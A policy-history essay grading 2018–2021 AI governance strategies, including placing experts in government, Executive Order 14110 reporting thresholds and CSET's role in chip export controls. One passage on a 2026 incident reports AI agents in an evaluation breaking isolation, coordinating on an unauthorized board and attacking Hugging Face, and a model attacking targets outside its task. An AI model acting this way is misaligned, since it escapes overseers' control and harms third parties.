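# How the AI governance strategies of 2018–2021 fared against later events

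## What the strategists of 2018–2021 expected, and how to grade it

AI governance is the work of shaping the institutions, laws, treaties, company policies, technical standards and informal research norms under which people build and use artificial intelligence. Between 2018 and 2021, a small field grew around one part of this work, preparing for AI systems far more capable than those of the day. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, defined the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". Its companion field, AI safety, deals with the technical question of how to build such systems.

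People in AI governance had to explain to donors and recruits how a paper or a job would make advanced AI safer. Such an explanation, called a theory of impact, lays out the causal steps from an activity to the outcome its backers hope for. Ten of these theories, from placing experts in government to working through state legislatures, are now old enough to compare with events.

### The organisations

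The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was a research group inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its director was Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics. In a May 2018 interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he put its size at "almost a dozen" people who were still working out which problems were important and tractable. At the end of 2020, it had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators (GovAI, 2020).

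The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. It opened in early 2019 under Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Georgetown announced it in *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*, and within a few years CSET had grown to more than 50 full-time staff.

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It gave CSET $55 million over five years (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019). That averages $11 million a year, roughly a twentieth of the foundation's annual giving across its main causes, which *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* put at over $200 million.

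80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with large social effects, supplied recruits for AI governance. Its *Working in US AI policy* (2019) urged Americans to build expertise for government work on AI. The original summary said there was "room for hundreds of people", at a time when GovAI had only a small staff.

These organisations overlapped. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then been a research affiliate of Dafoe's centre. The ten strategies work poorly as independent trials because many of the same people and much of the same money supported them.

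All four organisations believed that the most important decisions still lay ahead. In his agenda, Dafoe cited a survey in which AI researchers gave roughly a 10 per cent chance of radically transformative AI within one decade and 25 per cent within two, though he warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable. He also asked what a leading laboratory should do, and who should advise it, if a year from then it saw a path to superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion, six to 24 months away. Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more frequent demands for action if research kept up its pace. Much of the field was preparing for what GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance* called a "constitutional moment", a chance to create institutions that last.

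### Dafoe's asset-decision model

The fullest theory of impact from these years is Dafoe's essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020). Dafoe wrote it mainly for readers who give great weight to the long-term future, and he began with their disagreement about the danger. Some feared a single AI system vastly more intelligent than people, which makes the few groups likely to build it the natural place to work. Others expected many AI systems and services that together outperform humans. Most economists saw a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity, able to shift wealth and military power without superintelligence, and on that view regulators and diplomats matter as much as laboratories. Dafoe took all three views seriously and called for a broad portfolio of work.

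He then proposed a two-stage model. At some point, powerful people such as AI researchers, chief executives, generals and heads of state will make important decisions, and research done now should produce assets that help them decide well. These assets include technical solutions, strategic insights, competent advisers and the reputation that gets those advisers a hearing.

Which assets to fund depends on where one thinks the value of research lies. What Dafoe called the product model places it in written answers to specific questions. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model because everyone could foresee what the finished product was for. His field-building model places most of the value in the effects on people during the work. They grow more competent, gain authority, meet officials, and train junior colleagues who move on to other posts. Dafoe estimated that "perhaps ~80%" of the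 value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. For technical AI safety, he gave the written product a larger share, though still under half. Open Philanthropy also spent along these lines. Its grant of about $2.5 million to GovAI paid for research and "a talent pipeline".

Dafoe gave no calculation for the 80 per cent, and it is hard to think of an observation that would lower the figure to 40. He blamed the popularity of the product model on researchers' incentives, since grant applicants like to promise a concrete result. But researchers also have an incentive to favour the field-building model, because a group that counts its own growth as impact will seldom have to report a lack of impact.

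He thought that writing good papers might still be the best way to get the by-products, much as governments fund basic science on its merits and get trained scientists as a result. In a footnote he added that written answers become more valuable as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent, with the drafting of a constitution for a new institution as the extreme case. By that reasoning, the 80 per cent figure applies to 2020, and the share should fall as decisions come nearer.

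The essay's clearest prediction concerns international control of AI. Dafoe wrote that any attempt to write a plan or blueprint many years in advance "is almost guaranteed to fail", because too much depends on facts that nobody has yet: which states are competing, how they perceive the risks, and which inputs to AI development someone can control. He still considered planning worthwhile, because planners learn from it and can adapt what they learned when the time comes.

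Dafoe's example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945–46. H.G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that only global control could prevent an arms race. That foresight did not amount to a usable plan. The outcome depended on Soviet-American bargaining, espionage, the technical details of making and monitoring bomb material, and a few men. The most serious proposal, the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project, almost scuttled it. In Dafoe's judgement, Bernard Baruch, who took it to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that a field needs experts on many subjects who can adapt to the case at hand and who have "trusted access" to the people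 making the decisions.

The example proves less than that, because Bush and Oppenheimer had both the competence and the access, and international control of nuclear weapons still failed. Two years before the essay, Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that he would largely blame Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure. If he was right, better-prepared Americans might have changed very little.

### Ten strategies

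Open Philanthropy had its own reason to fund research and people first. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, it admitted that it often could not tell whether reaching a policy goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring developers in states with lower safety standards. The foundation called this "sign uncertainty", and it kept the foundation from funding work towards many policy goals.

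The strategies below differ in how fully anyone spelled them out. Words in italics mark steps that are inferences from the early text.

| Strategy | Early statement | Expected causal chain |
|---|---|---|
| Placing experts in government before a crisis | 80,000 Hours, 2019: good scenarios are likelier with more thoughtful AI experts in government | People build expertise → they take government posts → *a crisis forces a decision* → they help to prevent a race to the bottom on safety |
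| Export controls on AI chips | Open Philanthropy, January 2019: CSET will study foreign technology and offer policy options on AI and computing | Analysts brief officials → *officials restrict sales of chips → rival states' access to computing power narrows* |
| Choosing research over public advocacy | Open Philanthropy, late 2020: few policy goals are clearly good | Researchers learn which goals would help → funders back those goals → *governments avoid harmful early rules* |
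| Relationships with the leaders of AI companies | Dafoe, September 2020: help the groups most likely to build superintelligence | *Advisers win the leaders' trust* → companies improve their culture and safety expertise → the transition goes better |
| Binding companies in advance | GovAI, 2020: the windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits | A company commits early → it earns a vast share of the world economy → it pays out for the common good |
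| Industry bodies and voluntary commitments | GovAI, 2020: Dafoe's framework for collective commitments by developers | Developers commit together to responsible decisions → *none loses ground by being careful* |
| Technical standards | Dafoe, August 2018: third-party standards and verification as a research topic | *Experts help to write standards → companies follow them → outsiders can check → rivals race less* |
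| European regulation as a global standard | GovAI, 2020: advice to the European Commission on its AI white paper | The EU adopts good rules → risks to Europeans fall → *companies and states elsewhere follow the same rules* |
| International principles, summits and safety institutes | Dafoe, September 2020: international control as one of the most important subproblems | Experts gain competence and access → competition between states turns dangerous → experts help to form a plan → *states agree to it* |
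| State legislatures and party politics in the United States | Dafoe, August 2018: public opinion and regulation as a research topic | *Researchers learn what voters want → legislators respond → state laws bind companies* |

The last row has the least evidence behind it. When writers of the time advised Americans to go into government, they meant the federal government, and the chain through the states is almost entirely a later idea. Some people had doubts about Europe from the start. When a reader of the 80,000 Hours announcement asked whether work in the European Union could matter as much, the reply was that it would probably be valuable, although few if any of the very top AI companies were based there.

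### Five links

Dafoe's two stages are too coarse for grading because much can go wrong between owning an asset and making the world safer, so we divide the path into five links.

- **Preparation**: the asset exists, whether it is a trained person, a paper or a relationship.
- **Opening**: a decision comes up on which the asset bears.
- **Influence**: the asset changes the decision.
- **Durability**: the decision lasts.
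- **Effect**: conduct or risk changes as a result.

In this invented case, four of the five links hold but the risk doesn't change. A charity trains a microbiologist to test AI models, and she joins the staff of a parliamentary committee. This completes the preparation. A year later an accident makes headlines and the committee starts to draft a bill on AI, which gives her an opening. She persuades the members to add a clause requiring companies to test every large model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a pathogen. Nobody else had thought of it, so the influence link holds. The clause then survives a lawsuit and a change of government. But every company it covers was already running that test, and the developers who skip the test train models too small for the clause to cover, so nobody behaves differently.

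The charity would have had good news to report at every stage. Staff, briefings and clauses are easy to count, and they all come early in the chain.

The links' probabilities also multiply. If each of the five links has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵). At 90 per cent per link, the chance is only about 59 per cent.

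Research does sometimes lead to policy and then to results, and Open Philanthropy took one such case as its inspiration. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his co-authors wrote a report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication. Carter then helped to draft the resulting law, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The foundations' share in that success is less clear, because Carter himself recalled that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he arrived. Even in this model case, we don't know what would have happened without him. The asset that gave Carter access to the senators was a written report, delivered when the problem had become urgent,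 which fits Dafoe's footnote better than his 80 per cent estimate.

### Predictions and reasons

Two of the ten strategies, experts in government and international agreements, came with predictions that events could contradict. Open Philanthropy expected more frequent demands for government action if research stayed fast, and 80,000 Hours thought the US government would likely be a key actor. Dafoe predicted that early blueprints for international agreements would fail. None of these predictions has a date, so a grader still has to decide how long to wait before judging them.

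The other eight are mostly reasons to act. GovAI told the European Commission that its proposed measures could mitigate risks, a claim so weak that it could hardly prove false. The windfall clause requires a payout only once a company captures an extremely large part of the world economy, so the lack of one before then is no evidence either way. Dafoe's case for working closely with leading companies depended on how much one feared a single superintelligent system. His framework for collective commitments was a proposal, and Open Philanthropy's preference for research was a way of acting under uncertainty. On chips, standards and state politics, the early texts offered little more than subjects for research.

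Reasons of this kind are harder to grade because the people who gave them had already allowed for failure. 80,000 Hours called government work on AI high-risk and high-reward, and warned that a whole career in it might have little social impact. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If that grant achieves nothing, which is the most likely result, marking the funder down for that alone would be outcome bias, the error of judging a decision by its result instead of by what people knew when they made it. If the grant instead had a 40 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value would fall to 20 units, or $50,000 a unit. By the funder's own arithmetic, a grader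 should therefore be lenient about strategies that achieved nothing and much less lenient about any that backfired.

The premises of such a bet are easier to check than the bet itself. 80,000 Hours assumed that there was room for hundreds of people in roles that might one day affect AI policy. We can check whether those roles opened up and people with the right training filled them. If not, the first premise was wrong.

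## Placing experts in government before a crisis

Niel Bowerman's 2019 guide to US AI policy for 80,000 Hours asked readers to start work years before they would be needed. Security clearances and senior posts take a long time to get, and in an emergency political leaders mostly call people they already know. CSET opened the same year to build up a pool of such people in Washington. Dafoe counted "placing junior researchers" among the benefits of research, and he wanted the field to be "in position and ready to formulate a plan" when the time came. Experts would then already be in government if GovAI's "constitutional moment" arrived.

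### How a policy window works

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments ignore a subject for years and then act on it within months. He described three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a shocking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals with little public attention. The politics stream consists of elections, new administrations, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

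A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes leaders want to act. Someone then has to present a finished proposal as a solution to the problem before the window closes. That happens when leaders believe they have dealt with the issue, when the event drops out of the news, when sympathetic officials leave, or when nobody has a workable proposal.

In this model, experts can rarely create a policy window, but they can make sure that a proposal exists and that someone with access to policymakers is ready to promote it. The next election may bring in people who never wanted the proposal and who could undo whatever the experts gained.

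### The people in place by 2023

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy there. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the arrangement, using personnel records. Buchanan joined under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

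A second route brought in junior people. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reports that Horizon then helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows.

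By October 2023, fellows were working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license AI developers. Current and former fellows also held posts in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

The roles that 80,000 Hours had predicted did open up, and trained people filled some of them. The numbers were small, with "more than a dozen" funded AI fellows compared with the "room for hundreds" described in 2019, though fellowships were only one way into these roles. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. However, Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, and the figure covers only careers, which belong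 to the preparation link.

### The window of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. No accident had happened, and Leicht (2024) points out in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that most of the feared capabilities did not yet exist. But officials could try the product themselves, and in spring 2023 well-known scientists and executives signed public warnings about AI.

When Congress wanted witnesses, the organisations that had prepared could supply them. Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation with many government contracts, appeared before the House Science Committee in June. So did CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick. At a Senate hearing in September, two of the three witnesses were Murdick and Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony had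 "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Congress still passed no law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), and the policies that resulted came from the executive branch.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it concerned matters such as civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI, while section 4 dealt with safety and security. Two days later his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was its head of AI safety. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* attacked the plan to hire him because he had estimated a 50 per cent chance of doom once AI reached human level.

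Britain moved earlier, announcing a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Jade Leung, formerly of GovAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. Her career is among the closest matches to the theory, since she moved from writing about what governments could do to running a government body's technical work.

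### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad powers to make companies supply goods and services for national defence. Executive Order 14110 used the act to require companies developing the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the security around their models and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

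This idea did not come from the field's early papers. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) reviewed ten powers that the US government might use on AI and ranked the Act eighth by likelihood of use. They found it "difficult to imagine" why or how officials would apply the Act's main provisions to AI software, because these cover supplies whose quantity matters. But they could picture officials using the Act to obtain specialised chips or time in private data centres.

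They made no policy recommendations and did not discuss compulsory reporting. Their account of Title VII, which contains the Act's general provisions, covered foreign takeovers, voluntary agreements with industry and a reserve of executives for emergencies. It left out the section 705 power to collect information from companies, which the Commerce Department later relied on. They thought the Act was unlikely to be used "outside of substantial rise in national security concerns". Those concerns did rise, so their forecast was not exactly wrong. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* was more hopeful, calling the Act one of the most important potential tools for governing AI, though it needed updating.

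Matheny (2023) made the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April 2023. He advised the Defense Department to use the Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He had commented on the 2021 review and was acknowledged in it, but this is weak evidence that the review influenced him. A former head of the intelligence services' research agency hardly needed to learn about the Act from a GovAI paper, and the review, if anything, leaned against the proposal.

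### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

A reporting rule needs a threshold that separates large models from ordinary ones. In April, Matheny set it at 10²⁷ "bit operations" per training run. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), presented to the House in June, used 10²⁶ operations and left out the Defense Production Act. In September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) kept the June figure, attached heavier duties to it and described a system at that threshold as several times larger than any yet made.

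| Date in 2023 | Proposal or rule | Training run above | Computing cluster above | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Matheny, to the Senate | 10²⁷ bit operations | 1,000 AI chips | Report, under the Defense Production Act |
| 22 June | Matheny, to the House | 10²⁶ operations | 1,000 AI chips | Report |
| 19 September | Alstott, to the Senate | 10²⁶ operations | 10,000 advanced AI chips | Report clusters, secure models, undergo independent assessment |
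| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁰ operations per second | Report, under the Defense Production Act |

The apparent tenfold cut from April to June may be hardly any change. Matheny did not define a bit operation. If it means one operation multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, then 10²⁷ bit operations equal about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations at 16 bits, or about 1.25 × 10²⁶ at 8 bits.

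The threshold for clusters changed much more. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. A cluster therefore needed about 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips to reach the order's threshold, compared with 1,000 in Matheny's proposals. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

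Matheny and Alstott had both left government by the time Biden signed the executive order. Buchanan, a former colleague of Matheny's, was the White House special adviser on AI. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, oversaw the work on the order, and Gina Raimondo ran the Commerce Department. This differed a little from the 2019 plan, since the people who had text for the order were outside government. Their earlier government service probably mattered more to RAND's access than any post RAND's people held at the time.

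### How much RAND changed the order

Press reports give better evidence of RAND's influence than the resemblance of the texts does. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

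Both accounts of the December report appear in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) from Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican. Cruz also overstated the overlap when he claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted the government to require security around frontier models, but the order only required companies to report what security they had. It asked for the companies' own test results instead of the independent assessments he wanted, with the possibility of holding back an unsafe model. Section 4 does not include his "safe harbor" for sharing safety problems. The order came closer to his recommendation on gene synthesis, though there it relied mostly on conditions attached to federal research money.

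On the day of Matheny's April testimony, Alstott emailed a bolder, detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. The plan had even less success, as neither Congress nor the order created a licence.

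The matching threshold is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it seems, because anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest existing models had few powers of ten to choose from. The choice of the Defense Production Act is stronger evidence, since specialists had struggled two years earlier to see how it would apply. Together with Matheny's own statement, it makes RAND's influence on the reporting rule likely. It is harder to say how far the White House would have gone without RAND, because Buchanan and his colleagues might have found the same legal power themselves.

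### The dispute over the fellows

On 13 October 2023, two weeks before the order, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It described Horizon as a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", and it set out the foundation's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in 2021. The foundation had granted CSET a further $42 million in 2021. In 2023 it granted RAND more than $15 million, which Matheny could spend at his discretion.

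Some critics raised ethical concerns. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Other critics objected to the priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to speculative disasters would displace work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

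Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He and Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, pointed to older fellowships that also pay for congressional staff. Levine denied any financial motive and argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. The senators' offices said senators made their own decisions. Young's office added that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI.

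The denial about screening needs a qualification. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview, so the document shows an initial preference more than a test of belief. A few days after Politico's report, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that the foundation was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" describes Alstott's email better than the fellowship, since Horizon listed some of the fellows' placements on its own website.

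The investigation established less about the fellows' influence than its headline suggested. It showed that two fellows were in a closed Senate forum and quoted a programme page saying that fellows would help to draft legislation, but it did not identify a clause that a fellow had changed. The best evidence that this network influenced a decision concerns RAND's senior staff. Supporters of the fellowships also lack proof that fellows made a difference, because such proof would help their critics too, and nobody involved has much reason to publish it.

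Criticism of these placements continued into 2026. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, from December 2025, describes how opponents of AI regulation used Horizon in their campaign against people close to Anthropic. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that some people saw a conflict of interest in Buchanan's hiring, though it added that his and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean that donors dictated their opinions. Buchanan answered that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had reported only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same hiring law. A funder weighing this strategy in 2019 would have had reason to count such attacks among its risks, because people placed with one donor's money are easy to present as a faction.

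### What survived 2025

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but never completed it. RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and said Congress should consider something more permanent. The order's reporting requirement did not last, but California and New York later wrote its threshold of 10²⁶ operations into their own AI laws.

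In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and dropped part of its purpose. He told it to test models for demonstrable national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, through voluntary agreements with companies. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American firms. The government thus kept its capacity to test models, even though the officials now in charge had rejected the policy under which that capacity was created.

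In Britain, Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The renamed institute focused more narrowly on crime and national security and less on bias and free speech. Leicht had already called the UK the exception in a generally poor record. The institute had attracted little partisan hostility, but it had no power to stop a model's release.

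Leicht thought that safety advocates had used the first policy window badly. In his view, they sought binding rules against dangers that did not yet exist, which meant accepting immediate burdens for future benefits. He also thought their warnings about AI-designed pathogens went beyond the evidence and damaged their credibility. He would have put the effort into building and protecting public institutions, whose advice would be influential when the next window opened. He granted that this argument fails for anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance.

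The events of 2025 partly support him, since both institutes outlasted Biden's executive order. But the US institute survived because a hostile administration found a use for it. Biden's reporting requirement was also among the mildest rules available, so its end is better evidence about executive orders than about the effects of asking for too much.

The evidence is weakest for the order's effect on companies. Alstott estimated that no model existing when he testified would have crossed the reporting threshold. The order was in force only long enough to cover the first training runs that did. No company is publicly known to have delayed or changed a model because of a report it had to file.

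### The second window, in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The strategists had pictured this kind of event in 2019, a serious failure at a leading developer in which systems acted outside their limits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

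Trained people were ready, but the first to examine the case worked outside government. METR and Redwood Research, both safety organisations, published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's own report. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the large AI companies is a weaker example of a response because, according to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

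Britain's institute had the expertise its founders had hoped for. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, with safeguards, more than three weeks before The Next Web's report. Leicht's prediction that established institutions would be heard holds up as far as is publicly known, but the British government's September update on AI listed no bill on frontier models.

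Political conditions in Washington were unfavourable to the policy texts written in 2023. On 9 September OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national rules, and within days Trump dismissed the need for guardrails. By early October his administration had responded with a voluntary accord with six companies and a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. There was no public sign that anyone in the White House had taken up compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act, although the wording had existed for three years and the danger was now much easier to show. The problem that the field had prepared for now had political attention, but the people best placed to use the field's proposals no longer worked for the president.

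## Export controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This was a much more forceful step than the executive order on AI that Biden issued a year later. CSET had published papers on the subject since 2019, and several of its former staff had gone to work in the White House. No other major decision in the field's history is as closely connected to early research and to experts who had moved into government.

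### Why chips looked controllable

Chips are physical goods that an inspector can count, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and older ones are a poor substitute. Khan (2019) wrote in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that training a leading system could cost tens of millions of dollars on specialised AI chips and orders of magnitude more without them.

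Few companies can make advanced chips. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 chipmakers that could make, or planned to make, transistors of 180 nanometres (nm) or smaller. Only three of them could make, or planned to make, transistors at 5 nm, the most advanced size at the time. American, Dutch and Japanese firms hold over 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking machinery, according to CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*.

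### The CSET papers

Saif Khan, a CSET research fellow, identified lithography as the main chokepoint in China's supply of AI chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and Khan singled out two kinds. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, are needed to make 5 nm chips. Argon fluoride immersion machines, sold by ASML and Nikon of Japan, make chips between 45 and 7 nm. Equipment for deposition, etching and process control, mostly American and Japanese, was a secondary chokepoint.

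Khan expected that if all three countries cut off supply, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best, while leading AI chips were typically made at 16 nm or smaller. He thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years.

These machines already needed export licences, but governments usually granted them. Khan and his co-author Carrick Flynn wanted governments to refuse by default. They calculated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity would then fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent measured in transistors. They assumed that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nm and below as imported machines wore out and Chinese firms failed to maintain them.

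Khan and Flynn wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips so that democracies could refuse to supply its military and surveillance agencies. They therefore wanted to continue selling China chips for peaceful commercial use. In a footnote, they warned that restricting chips before controls on chipmaking equipment took effect might be inadvisable, because Chinese customers would turn to Chinese factories.

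### How closely the rule matched

By October 2022, Khan had joined the National Security Council staff, where Tarun Chhabra, another former CSET fellow, ran the technology directorate. Matheny had already left, and Flynn had run for Congress in Oregon and lost.

| Subject | Khan and Flynn, 2020 | Rule of 7 October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Refuse lithography machines for 45 nm and below, then other chokepoint equipment | Restrict equipment, and help from Americans, for factories making advanced chips (for processors, roughly 16 nm and below) |
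| AI chips | Keep selling for peaceful commercial use | Require a licence, normally refused, for the most powerful chips |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Perhaps supply existing plants but refuse upgrades | Decide case by case |
| Allies | Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | Act alone at first |

The rule's equipment controls were narrower than the proposal and resembled a fallback in Khan's 2019 paper. Khan wrote that if the Dutch would not take part, the United States and Japan could restrict the deposition, etching and process-control machines in which their own firms were dominant. The United States started with its own part of such a plan. Japan and the Netherlands joined in 2023 (Foundation for American Innovation, *Letting China Dominate Legacy Chip Production Would Be a Catastrophic Mistake*).

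Officials restricted exports of the chips themselves earlier than Khan and Flynn had advised. They therefore can't have simply followed the papers, even though one of their authors was working in government.

### Whether officials would have acted anyway

The first Trump administration used the same methods before CSET existed. In 2018 it imposed strict export controls on Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that was starting up a $6 billion factory. American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their support staff, and the company halted production. The administration also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch did not renew the licence. Khan and Flynn cited both cases and called the Dutch decision "a commendable start to our suggested approach". The block on EUV exports to China, the most valuable restriction in their plan, was already in place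 when they published it.

*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, likewise dates key parts of the strategy to Trump's first term and a great expansion to Biden's presidency. Two months before the rule, Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories.

Some tightening was therefore very likely even without CSET. Concern about China explains the form of the new controls less well. The action against Fujian Jinhua applied to one company, whereas the 2022 rule set technical limits for a whole country and covered chips, machines and expertise together. Setting such limits requires people who know what each machine does, and Khan was one of the few who had published on that. CSET probably affected the design of the controls and may have brought them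 forward, though the evidence is circumstantial.

### Tightening, then bargaining

For two years, every change made the controls stricter. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just within the limits, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the limits to cover them. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

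Trump's second administration kept the legal framework but treated its strictness as negotiable. In April 2025 it required licences to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In July it promised to grant the licences, during a trade truce in which China released more rare-earth minerals. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the H20 restrictions "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

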